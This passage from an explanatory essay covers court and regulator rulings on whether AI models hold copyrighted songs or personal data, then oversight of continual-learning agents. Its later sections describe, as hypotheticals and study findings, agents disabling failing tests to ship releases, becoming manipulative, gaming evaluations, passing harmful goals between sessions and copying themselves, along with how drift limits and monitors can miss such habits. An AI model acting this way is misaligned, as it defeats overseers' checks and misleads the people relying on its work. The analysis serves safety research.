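According to the court's press release, which DATEV published, the generated music contained recognizable elements of the originals. The court compared the music with the training data, ruled out chance and concluded that two versions of Suno's model contained the songs. This is stronger evidence of memorization than resemblance alone, because the prompts didn't supply the melodies. Suno argued that detailed prompts had narrowed the possible results. Lyrics do constrain a tune's rhythm, but they hardly determine its melody.

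The judges also applied American law to the training, which had taken place in the United States. They rejected Suno's defense of fair use, an American rule that allows some unlicensed copying. Two American judges had accepted that defense in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*. But as Ahmed and colleagues point out, the plaintiffs in those cases hadn't shown that the models could reproduce substantial parts of their books. The Munich court cited the same difference to distinguish its own case. Whether someone has extracted a work from a model may therefore affect the legal outcome.

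The court ordered Suno to stop the infringements, disclose information about its use of the works and pay damages. The same court ruled against OpenAI, so the Suno ruling isn't independent confirmation of that decision. The Suno ruling isn't final, and Mondaq's *GEMA v. Suno* reports that Suno intends to appeal.

### Articles that a chatbot looks up

The first case about generative AI to reach the Court of Justice of the European Union mainly concerns retrieved text. The Hungarian publisher Like Company sued Google because Gemini had summarized its news articles. Mondaq's *CJEU To Rule On AI Chatbots And Copyright In Landmark Case* describes the main example, an article about a singer's plan to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. Google argued that Gemini doesn't store or retrieve copies of articles but generates new text from probabilities.

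The Hungarian court asked whether training a model on articles counts as copying them, whether the text and data mining exception allows it, and whether a chatbot's answers can infringe a publisher's rights. In an opinion on 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised the Court not to answer the questions about training, because there was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on these articles. He added that the exception would in principle allow such training. Hannes Snellman's *AI And Copyright* (2026) notes that the exception depends on conditions such as lawful access to the works, and that each case would still need its own assessment.

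Gemini can find articles online while it is responding. In Advocate General Szpunar's view, this may infringe a publisher's rights in two situations, according to Society for Computers & Law's *Advocate General gives opinion on AI chatbots using online news articles*. One is when the chatbot gets round a paywall or another effective technical barrier. The other is when the answer reuses so much of the article's wording that users no longer need to read the original. Publishers don't own the facts, so Gemini may report that a singer wants to bring dolphins to a lake. The provider is responsible if infringement is part of its business model or if it hasn't taken credible steps to prevent it.

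*Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (Landauro and Foo, 2026) reports that the EU court will rule in the coming months. The court usually follows its adviser but doesn't have to. If it follows him in this case, an operator could face more legal risk from an article its chatbot looks up than from one its model learned from. The operator could reduce that risk without changing the model's weights, by removing the publisher from its search results or shortening the quotations.

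Szpunar's view on training doesn't necessarily contradict the Munich rulings, because the exception could allow the copies made during training but not those that remain in the finished model. If the Court doesn't answer the training questions, it probably won't decide whether weights can contain copies, and the appeal courts in Germany and England may continue to give different answers.

An Indian court has also treated training as probably lawful. Mint's *OpenAI Challenges Delhi High Court Ruling On India’s Copyright Law* (2026) reports on a July 2026 interim order in the news agency ANI's case against OpenAI. The Delhi High Court held that Indian law applied because OpenAI had accessed ANI's material from within India, but that training appeared to fall under India's fair dealing exception. In November, OpenAI appealed the finding that Indian law applies to training on foreign servers.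 The court scheduled a hearing for 5 December 2026.

### Whether weights contain personal data

Privacy law clearly applies to saved memories. Loomba and Leong point out that operators can search the storage where these memories are kept, so ordinary duties of access, correction and deletion may apply. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be accurate, and California's privacy law lets people correct it. California's law also covers conclusions a company draws about someone in order to profile them. If a user asks for a cake for a friend and the assistant wrongly infers that the user is no longer allergic to gluten, the user could presumably have that saved note corrected even though they never said it.

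Regulators disagree about whether data protection duties apply to a model's weights. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority published a discussion paper arguing that a large language model doesn't store personal data. It reasoned that the model contains fragments of words and mathematical relationships between them, none of which identifies a person. It discounted attacks that extract training data because it considered the effort they require disproportionate. On this view, people can demand access, correction or deletion for a system's inputs and outputs, but not for the model itself. The authority also concluded that a company may lawfully use a model even if the training violated data protection law.

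The argument that a model stores only word fragments is weak, because a compressed file doesn't contain readable sentences either, yet it can hold a person's address. Whether extracting the data takes too much effort depends on the model and the person. An attacker would probably recover little about someone who appeared once in the training data, but two of the commercial models tested by Ahmed and colleagues reproduced most of a novel without any special effort to bypass their safeguards.

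In Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which represents the EU's national data protection authorities, said that whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous must be decided case by case. The probability that someone could extract data about people in the training text must be insignificant, and so must the probability that a user would obtain such data through questions, deliberately or not. The assessment must consider all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use. If a developer trained a model unlawfully, an authority can order the developer to erase the data set or even the model.

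This approach fits the experimental evidence better than Hamburg's general rule does, because models memorize some texts heavily and others hardly at all. But it requires developers to show that extraction is very unlikely, which a handful of failed attempts wouldn't do. The opinion guides the national authorities, whereas Hamburg's paper was only a contribution to the debate.

California's AB 1008, in force since 1 January 2025, specifies that personal information can exist in many formats, including compressed files and AI systems "capable of outputting personal information". Storing information as numerical weights therefore doesn't by itself exempt a model from the law. The wording is less clear about a model whose weights contain someone's address but whose output is filtered to block it. If prompts can get round the filter, the system is presumably still capable of outputting the address,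 but a court might decide otherwise if the filter has always worked.

South Korean law requires organizations to destroy personal data so that nobody can restore it. Under official guidelines, recovery must be impossible at a reasonable cost with current technology, according to a law firm's column in ZDNet Korea. Nobody has settled whether organizations must also remove a record's influence from a trained model. If they must, relearning tests would be more relevant evidence than a model's refusal to answer.

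On 29 May 2026, in *Laksh Singh Yadav v. Union of India*, the Delhi High Court held that the right to be forgotten is part of the fundamental right to privacy. People can ask for personal information in online court records to be removed or masked if keeping it available causes disproportionate harm. The ruling concerned court records, but *Individual privacy gets into AI tangle* (Mishra, 2026) reports that it led lawyers and technical experts to ask whether AI models would have to forget such information too.

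Several of the lawyers Mishra quotes considered complete removal from a model unrealistic and preferred to stop systems from disclosing the information. One suggested output filters, auditable records and, where feasible, unlearning. Raheel Patel, another lawyer, said the real test would come when someone asks a court to make an AI system forget what it has already learned. The May ruling didn't decide that question.

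### Removal and suppression meet different legal aims

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* argues that machine unlearning can't satisfy every legal demand, because removing data from a model and suppressing its outputs serve different legal aims. A person who asks a company to delete their data may want it to stop holding the data, even if its model never mentions them. A film studio may want a model to stop producing images of Spider-Man, regardless of which pictures it was trained on.

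Removal doesn't guarantee the result the studio wants. A model retrained without any copyrighted picture of Spiderman may still be able to draw him by combining other things it has learned. Removal works on particular items in a training set, but a model can learn the general concept of "Spiderman" from many items, and nobody can list them all. Similarly, deleting one record of a fact doesn't remove the fact if other records imply it.

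Suppression has the opposite problem, because an address hidden by a filter stays in the weights. Hiding it could be enough if the law restricts disclosure, but not if it prohibits storage. Filters also miss some cases and can't control what users do with the outputs they allow through. An image of Spider-Man might be lawful in a parody but not on merchandise, and the filter can't detect which the user intends to make.

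Of the two cases from November 2025, Getty's concerned generated images, and by Getty's account, blocking certain prompts was enough to settle that complaint. In GEMA's case, the Munich court found a copy in the model itself, so blocking prompts wouldn't resolve the complaint. The law may require developers to remove child sexual abuse material, because they mustn't possess it at all. But according to the paper, removal alone may not stop a model from generating similar material.

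*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* notes that it is still debated whether the GDPR's right to erasure applies to trained models as well as to their training data, although computer scientists often assume that it does. Deleting a whole model because one person asked would probably go too far, since the model also learned from thousands or millions of other people's data. A company could instead collect erasure requests and leave the requesters' data out when it next trains a model, but the old model would remain in use until then.

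The paper recommends that policymakers accept reasonable best efforts instead of expecting a perfect method. This is sensible where removal isn't feasible, but it gives companies an incentive to describe whatever is cheap as their best effort. To judge such a claim, a regulator would have to know whether the company had removed the data or only suppressed it, and often can't determine this from tests based on outputs.

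### What a ruling can show about a model

A court can establish facts that outside researchers can't access, because it can make a company disclose its training data and records and hear witnesses explain how the company built a model. In the Suno case, the court found that the company had copied songs from YouTube by bypassing a technical barrier. It also established which works were in the training data, something researchers usually have to guess for commercial models.

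Judges decide only the claims that the parties bring, on the evidence they present. The London court never had to rule on whether Stable Diffusion's outputs copied Getty's photographs. If both sides accept a technical claim, the court may adopt it without testing it. A ruling also applies to particular versions of a model, such as Suno's versions 3.5 and 4, which the developer may have replaced by the time an appeal ends.

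Legal terms can also differ in meaning from technical ones. When the Munich court calls a model a reproduction of a song, it means that the song is fixed in the model and that someone can make it perceptible again. That description doesn't establish how many weights are involved or whether an engineer could remove the song without damaging anything else. Similarly, the London court's finding that a model contains no copy doesn't rule out extracting a training image from it.

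An engineer may learn more from the evidence behind a ruling than from the ruling itself. If an answer contains a long passage from a song, the passage could have come from the weights, a web search or the user's prompt. A test with search switched off and a short prompt rules out the last two. Experts for both sides could repeat the test, and the result would still be useful if a higher court later changed the definition of a copy.

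Copyright rulings also reveal little about the facts a model holds, because copyright doesn't protect facts. A model may hold a person's birthday or address without reproducing any protected text. Questions about whether it holds them and whether the person can have them removed fall under data protection law, where regulators and legislators have so far offered more answers than the courts.

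## What the location of memory means for the oversight of AI systems

Courts and regulators have mostly asked what a finished model contains. Continual learning, in which a system keeps learning after its release, makes oversight harder for both the operator's staff and outside evaluators. An agent can save what it learns as notes or change its weights, and the choice may affect how well people can supervise it. Few experiments have compared how easy the two are to oversee, so the case for either rests mostly on argument and on evidence that researchers gathered for other purposes.

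### The case for readable memory

*Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, a forum post by researchers at the group Aether, recommends that future agents work much like Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Such an agent writes its memories in ordinary language and has to take a visible step to add one, and people can edit them. An overseer can then read what the agent has learned, compare this week's notes with last week's, and delete one note without changing the others.

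According to the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), an edit to a model's weights leaves no record of which fact it overwrote or how to restore it. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), an operator can delete a harmful retrieved document, but removing a harmful pattern from the weights is like "brain surgery", and nobody knows how to do it reliably. *RADE* (2026) therefore puts recent facts, user preferences and the state of current tasks in a fast layer of memory outside the model.

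Other proposals for external memory are less clearly about readable text. Eric Drexler's *Large Knowledge Models*, published in his newsletter *AI Prospects* in March 2025, proposes a store outside the language model that would collect knowledge and refine it based on its provenance and the agreement between sources. Together, the model and the store would act as a system with "scalable long-term memory". But Drexler describes the lookups as "latent-space RAG", meaning the model would retrieve numerical representations, which people can't read directly. Feldman and colleagues call Co-LMLM's memory "editable, human readable, auditable", which is true of its entries but not of the queries that select them.

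### What a test before release still covers

A further argument for external memory is that the weights stay as they were when evaluators tested them. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, give a description of learning systems that shows how far this argument goes. In simplified form, the probability of an answer *y* to an input *x* is

p(y | x, w, m)

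where *w* stands for the weights and *m* for everything the system has saved. Evaluators usually test a new model with its original weights *w*₀ and an empty memory. After a month, a user is dealing with *w*₀ and a month of notes, and nobody has tested that combination. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore count external stores as a form of continual learning too.

When memory is in a separate store, the operator keeps a fixed system to compare against. Emptying the store restores the system that evaluators tested, and running a task with and without one note shows what that note does. When memory is in the weights, the operator can still reload the original weights, but normally can't remove one lesson and leave the rest.

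*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, another post from the Aether series, points out that evaluators can generate a large artificial memory to test a system before release, but would struggle to imitate months of events that build on one another. The post expresses cautious optimism that ordinary tests will be enough if the memory is text and the system can't drift far from its tested version. Nobody has yet shown that such tests are enough for agents with months of memories.

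### When the weights change during use

In January 2026, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative noted that deployed models such as Claude and GPT-4 didn't learn while in use, so tests done before release stayed valid until the next version. If a model changed its weights during use, the test results would gradually stop describing the model people were using.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative illustrates this with a hypothetical programming assistant. Users sometimes object when it refuses a request, and many of them have a legitimate reason. If the assistant learns from user satisfaction, it may gradually refuse less often, even if no one attacks it. The updates change the same weights that hold its safety training, so nothing protects that training from being overwritten.

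The operator also has less control over what the model learns from. A developer can remove harmful examples from a training set, but an agent that learns on the job learns from whatever tasks it gets. A sales agent may become more manipulative because manipulation increases sales. What a model learns from a narrow task can also affect its other behavior in unexpected ways. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention a model that talked about goblins more often after developers rewarded it for a "Nerdy" personality. That happened in controlled training, where developers could study the new version before releasing it.

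Separate copies of a model would come to differ as they learned from different users. If 1,000 companies each had a copy that changed daily, the operator would have 365,000 versions to test in a year. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider it infeasible to fully test a general-purpose system after every change. They suggest letting a system learn in a simulated environment, pausing its learning at intervals to test it, and training a monitor to predict how its behavior will develop. If the system kept learning during the tests, it might learn to pass them instead of becoming safer.

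Such predictions may fail if small differences in experience lead to large differences in behavior. A single pair of almost identical copies that diverge is enough to show this sensitivity, but no number of trials in which copies keep behaving alike can rule it out.

Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also suggests requiring a model to stay within a measurable distance of its tested version. One common measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

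D = Σ p(y) · log(p(y) / p₀(y))

Here *p₀(y)* is the probability that the tested version chooses *y*, and *p(y)* is the probability that the updated version does. Suppose the tested version switches off a failing software test 1% of the time and the updated version does so 50% of the time, which gives a *D* of 1.61. If the agent faces this choice in only one of every thousand decisions and its other decisions haven't changed, the average *D* across all decisions is 0.0016. A shift from 1% to 2% on every decision would give a higher average, 0.0039. An update could therefore stay within a limit on the average and still introduce a serious habit that rarely comes up.

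*Angles of attack for continual learning safety* describes a version that would be more likely to catch it. The software adds up the divergence between the two models during each task and hands over to the tested model when the total gets too high. This requires running both models on every task, which may cost too much.

One clear benefit of learning in the weights is that overseers who find a mistake can train the deployed model to handle such cases properly, which may work better than adding another instruction to its input. Researchers at Aether caution that a method that teaches new skills well may not teach good behavior equally well.

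### A harmful habit learned on day 10

Suppose a company's programming agent learns from its work every day. On day 10, a release is late, and the agent gets it out by switching off a failing test. Nobody objects, so it keeps switching off failing tests until an engineer notices at the end of day 30.

If the agent learns by writing notes, the engineer can search them and may find one that reads, "When the payment test fails before a release, turn it off." The version history dates the note to day 10. The engineer deletes it and keeps everything else the agent has learned.

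By then, however, the agent may have written a release script that leaves out the test, and deleting the note doesn't change the script. Lin and colleagues describe a system that links each part of a saved skill to the runs that support it. If someone deletes one of those runs, the system hides the dependent skills from search until they are repaired. Another method traces which actions depended on a faulty memory and recomputes only the affected steps. This reduced the computation needed for recovery, but some faults came back.

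If the agent instead updates its weights once a day, they change according to

wₜ = wₜ₋₁ + u(wₜ₋₁, eₜ)

where *eₜ* is the agent's experience on day *t* and *u* is the update rule. The engineer could subtract the change made on day 10, but this wouldn't reliably remove the habit. Every later update started from weights that already contained it, and the agent's later experience includes more releases with the test switched off. That leaves three main options:

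- **Restore the checkpoint from day 9.** This removes the habit along with 21 days of useful learning.
- **Restore that checkpoint and repeat the training without the harmful episodes.** This keeps more of the learning, but the company needs a record of every episode and has to repeat up to 21 daily updates.
- **Train the current model to leave tests on.** This is quick and loses little, but the experiments on unlearning suggest that the habit may only be suppressed.

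Daily checkpoints can at least show when the habit began. If a test reliably detects the habit and the model never loses it after learning it, the engineer can find the day by testing about five checkpoints in a binary search, the method programmers use to find the first faulty version of their code.

Hu and colleagues list controlled rollback as an advantage of adapters, but removing an adapter that holds all 30 days of learning loses even more than restoring the system to its day 9 state.

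The notes have the advantage partly because the example states the habit in one clear sentence. The agent could instead have picked it up from twenty notes that praise fast releases and never mention tests. Lin and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which an agent's behavior changed depending on which experiences it retained, or the order in which the software consolidated them, even when each experience was valid. In such a case, the engineer might have to restore an old snapshot of the notes and lose three weeks of learning as well.

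### Dispositions in the weights

Deleting a note can't remove a tendency the model acquired in training. If training rewarded the agent for finished releases, it may switch off the test again the next time it is under pressure, even without a note. Overseers who read only the notes could overlook this tendency.

This is a good reason not to treat clean notes as proof of good behavior, but a weaker reason to have the model learn in its weights, since that would leave the old tendency in place and could add new ones. If the weights are fixed, evaluators can study the same dispositions for as long as the model is in service, and what they learn about one copy's weights applies to all the others.

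The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests dividing a model into a stable part for safety behavior and a changeable part for new learning. The experiments with removable modules make this seem more plausible, but they separated subjects such as virology, which are easier to define than a tendency to refuse harmful requests.

Overseers could also monitor the model's internal activity. For example, if they knew which 50 features produced refusals, they could check those features after each update and might find damage before the model's behavior changed. Current tools for this are designed for a model that stays the same, so researchers would need new ones to follow a feature through a million updates.

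### What a note means to the model

A note that looks harmless to a person may lead the model to act in a way that person didn't expect. For example, the note "the client cares most about deadlines" doesn't mention tests, but it could cause an agent to switch one off. In the session experiments by Yao and colleagues, an assistant acted on a preference without ever mentioning it.

The same difficulty arises with chain of thought, the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer. Overseers can read it for signs of trouble, but it may leave out things that influenced the answer. The researchers at Aether see readable memory as a complement to chain of thought, since the reasoning shows how the model approaches one task and the memory shows what it brings to every task. They report that other researchers expect the faithfulness of memories to become a separate research topic.

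An overseer can check how a stored note affects the system by changing the note and running the task again, which is slow but doesn't rely on the overseer's interpretation of the note's wording. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* also favors designs that make this effect easier to follow by letting people see how the system finds an entry and having the model discuss retrieved memories in its written reasoning.

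### Too many entries to read

Feldman and colleagues built a store with about 2.2 billion entries. A person reading one entry every second, without sleeping, would need about 70 years to read them all. An agent writes far fewer notes about its own work, but a company with thousands of agents would still accumulate more notes than its staff could read.

Overseers can check memory stored as text without reading all of it. They can search for a known problem, read only the entries added since the last review, or have another model check each entry before the agent saves it. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* makes a related point about dangerous knowledge, which someone could feed to an agent in small pieces that each look harmless. If the agent stores what it learns as text, a filter can examine the stored text as well as the incoming material.

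Automatic checks also miss problems. Filters can pass a plain false statement, and the searches in MemCut missed most of the records that together implied a secret. A harmful plan spread over many innocent-looking notes could escape detection in the same way. Readable memory therefore makes oversight possible at scale, but it does not guarantee that anyone will find a given problem.

### Plans that persist between sessions

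A model with fixed weights and no saved memory starts every session afresh, so any harmful plan it forms in one session is gone when that session ends. With external memory, the plan can carry over to later sessions.

Lin and colleagues describe experiments with agents whose instructions included harmful goals. The agents could save these goals for a later agent to pursue, even one built on a different model. When the researchers switched off the memory feature, some agents passed the goals on through shared files. The experiments show that agents can pass on a goal through memory, but not how often a model would form one by itself, since the goals came from the instructions.

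Text is also easy to copy. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* acknowledges this as one way text-based learning may be more dangerous. If everything an agent has learned is in a few files, the agent could start a copy of itself elsewhere without stealing any weights.

Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* found that Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos was the only place where an AI company had explicitly discussed this risk for a particular model. Redwood expects the risk to grow as agents become more capable and get more ways to keep information.

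These are good reasons to limit what an agent can save, but not reasons to store its memory in weights rather than text. Updates to shared weights would also carry a goal from one session to the next, in a form that nobody could read or delete separately. An agent that remembers nothing is safest in this respect, but it is also much less useful.

### Whether learning in the weights works better

The strongest case for weights concerns what an agent can learn. Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, accept that external memory was the right choice for products, but argue that it can generalize less well. They consider a subject with *k* basic concepts and a rule for combining any two of them. There are N = k(k − 1)/2 pairs. An agent with *n* different pairs in its store answers those correctly, and answers the rest with an accuracy of at most *a*.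 Its overall accuracy is therefore at most

n/N + (1 − n/N) · a

To reach a target accuracy *g* above *a*, it needs at least

n ≥ N · (g − a) / (1 − a)

stored examples. With 100 concepts, there are 4,950 pairs. If *a* is 60% and the target is 90%, the agent has to store at least 3,713 of them. A suitable learner that puts the rule into its weights needs a number of examples that depends on how complicated the rule is, which may be far smaller.

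The minimum depends on *a*, and it falls to zero if the model can work out the rule from a few examples in its context and reaches 90% on new pairs. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this, and they haven't tested the prediction on the largest models with equal computing power on both sides.

The evidence on whether memory works better in weights or in an external store is mixed. In one 2026 comparison, agents that stored lessons from their experience in weights did better than agents that stored them externally, and the gap was wider on unfamiliar types of question. In other studies, retrieval was particularly effective for adding facts, and fine-tuning generalized about as well as putting examples in the context. *Always-On Agents* cites a benchmark of long-term learning in which external memory outperformed weight updates, and forgetting worsened as the interaction went on.

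*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* quotes Steven Byrnes, who argues that an AI system couldn't invent one new field after another while keeping centuries of new ideas only in its context. He also doubts that language models could do this by updating their weights. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* replies that a system that takes over ordinary office work wouldn't need to learn in such an open-ended way.

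### Commercial pressure

*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) reports that most deployed agents use stores that people can inspect. Such stores are also easier for companies to manage, so for now companies and overseers have largely the same interests. Those interests might diverge if learning in the weights became cheap and worked better.

Some investors are already betting on models that keep learning in their weights after release. The venture capital firm a16z argues for such models in *Why we need continual learning* and claims that "real learning requires compression". Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* presents the start-up Engram, which shares its name with DeepSeek's memory design. The start-up's founders want to build a team's knowledge into a model's weights so that the model knows a company as well as an employee of several years does. Venture capital firms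 profit when such companies succeed, so these pages are better evidence of commercial interest than of technical progress.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative considered this fairly distant in January 2026, but *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that it may be closer than people commonly assume. The legal publication Lawfare says there are strong incentives to develop the technology and warns that a behavior the developer had removed could return through a customer's use of the model.

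The researchers at Aether think companies are somewhat unlikely to offer the public a model whose weights can change without limit. But if an openly available model of this kind proved much more capable, competitors might feel they had to follow. Companies could also keep such a model for internal use and release tested copies of it from time to time, which would protect their customers better than it would protect their own staff.

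Developers who start with text memories may be less inclined to move memory into the weights later. They build tools that depend on the text, share it between agents and read it to find faults. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* compares this to written reasoning, which is so useful to developers and overseers that a model reasoning in unreadable numbers would have to be considerably better to be adopted. But the post acknowledges that learning through written instructions doesn't yet match reinforcement learning, which changes the weights according to a reward.

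Many systems will probably keep memory in both the weights and a separate store. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) describes designs that keep facts in external stores and move only stable skills into the weights, and Xu and colleagues want separate rules for moving those skills. *Learning to Remember* (2026) recommends recording where each change to the weights came from and testing whether it affected anything else. An operator could limit weight changes to new versions that evaluators have tested, and keep the notes used to train each version. If a harmful habit then turned up in the weights, the operator could delete the notes it came from and retrain from the previous version. The system would keep the habit until the new version was ready, and the operator would have to remove from the saved notes anything that users had since asked it to delete.
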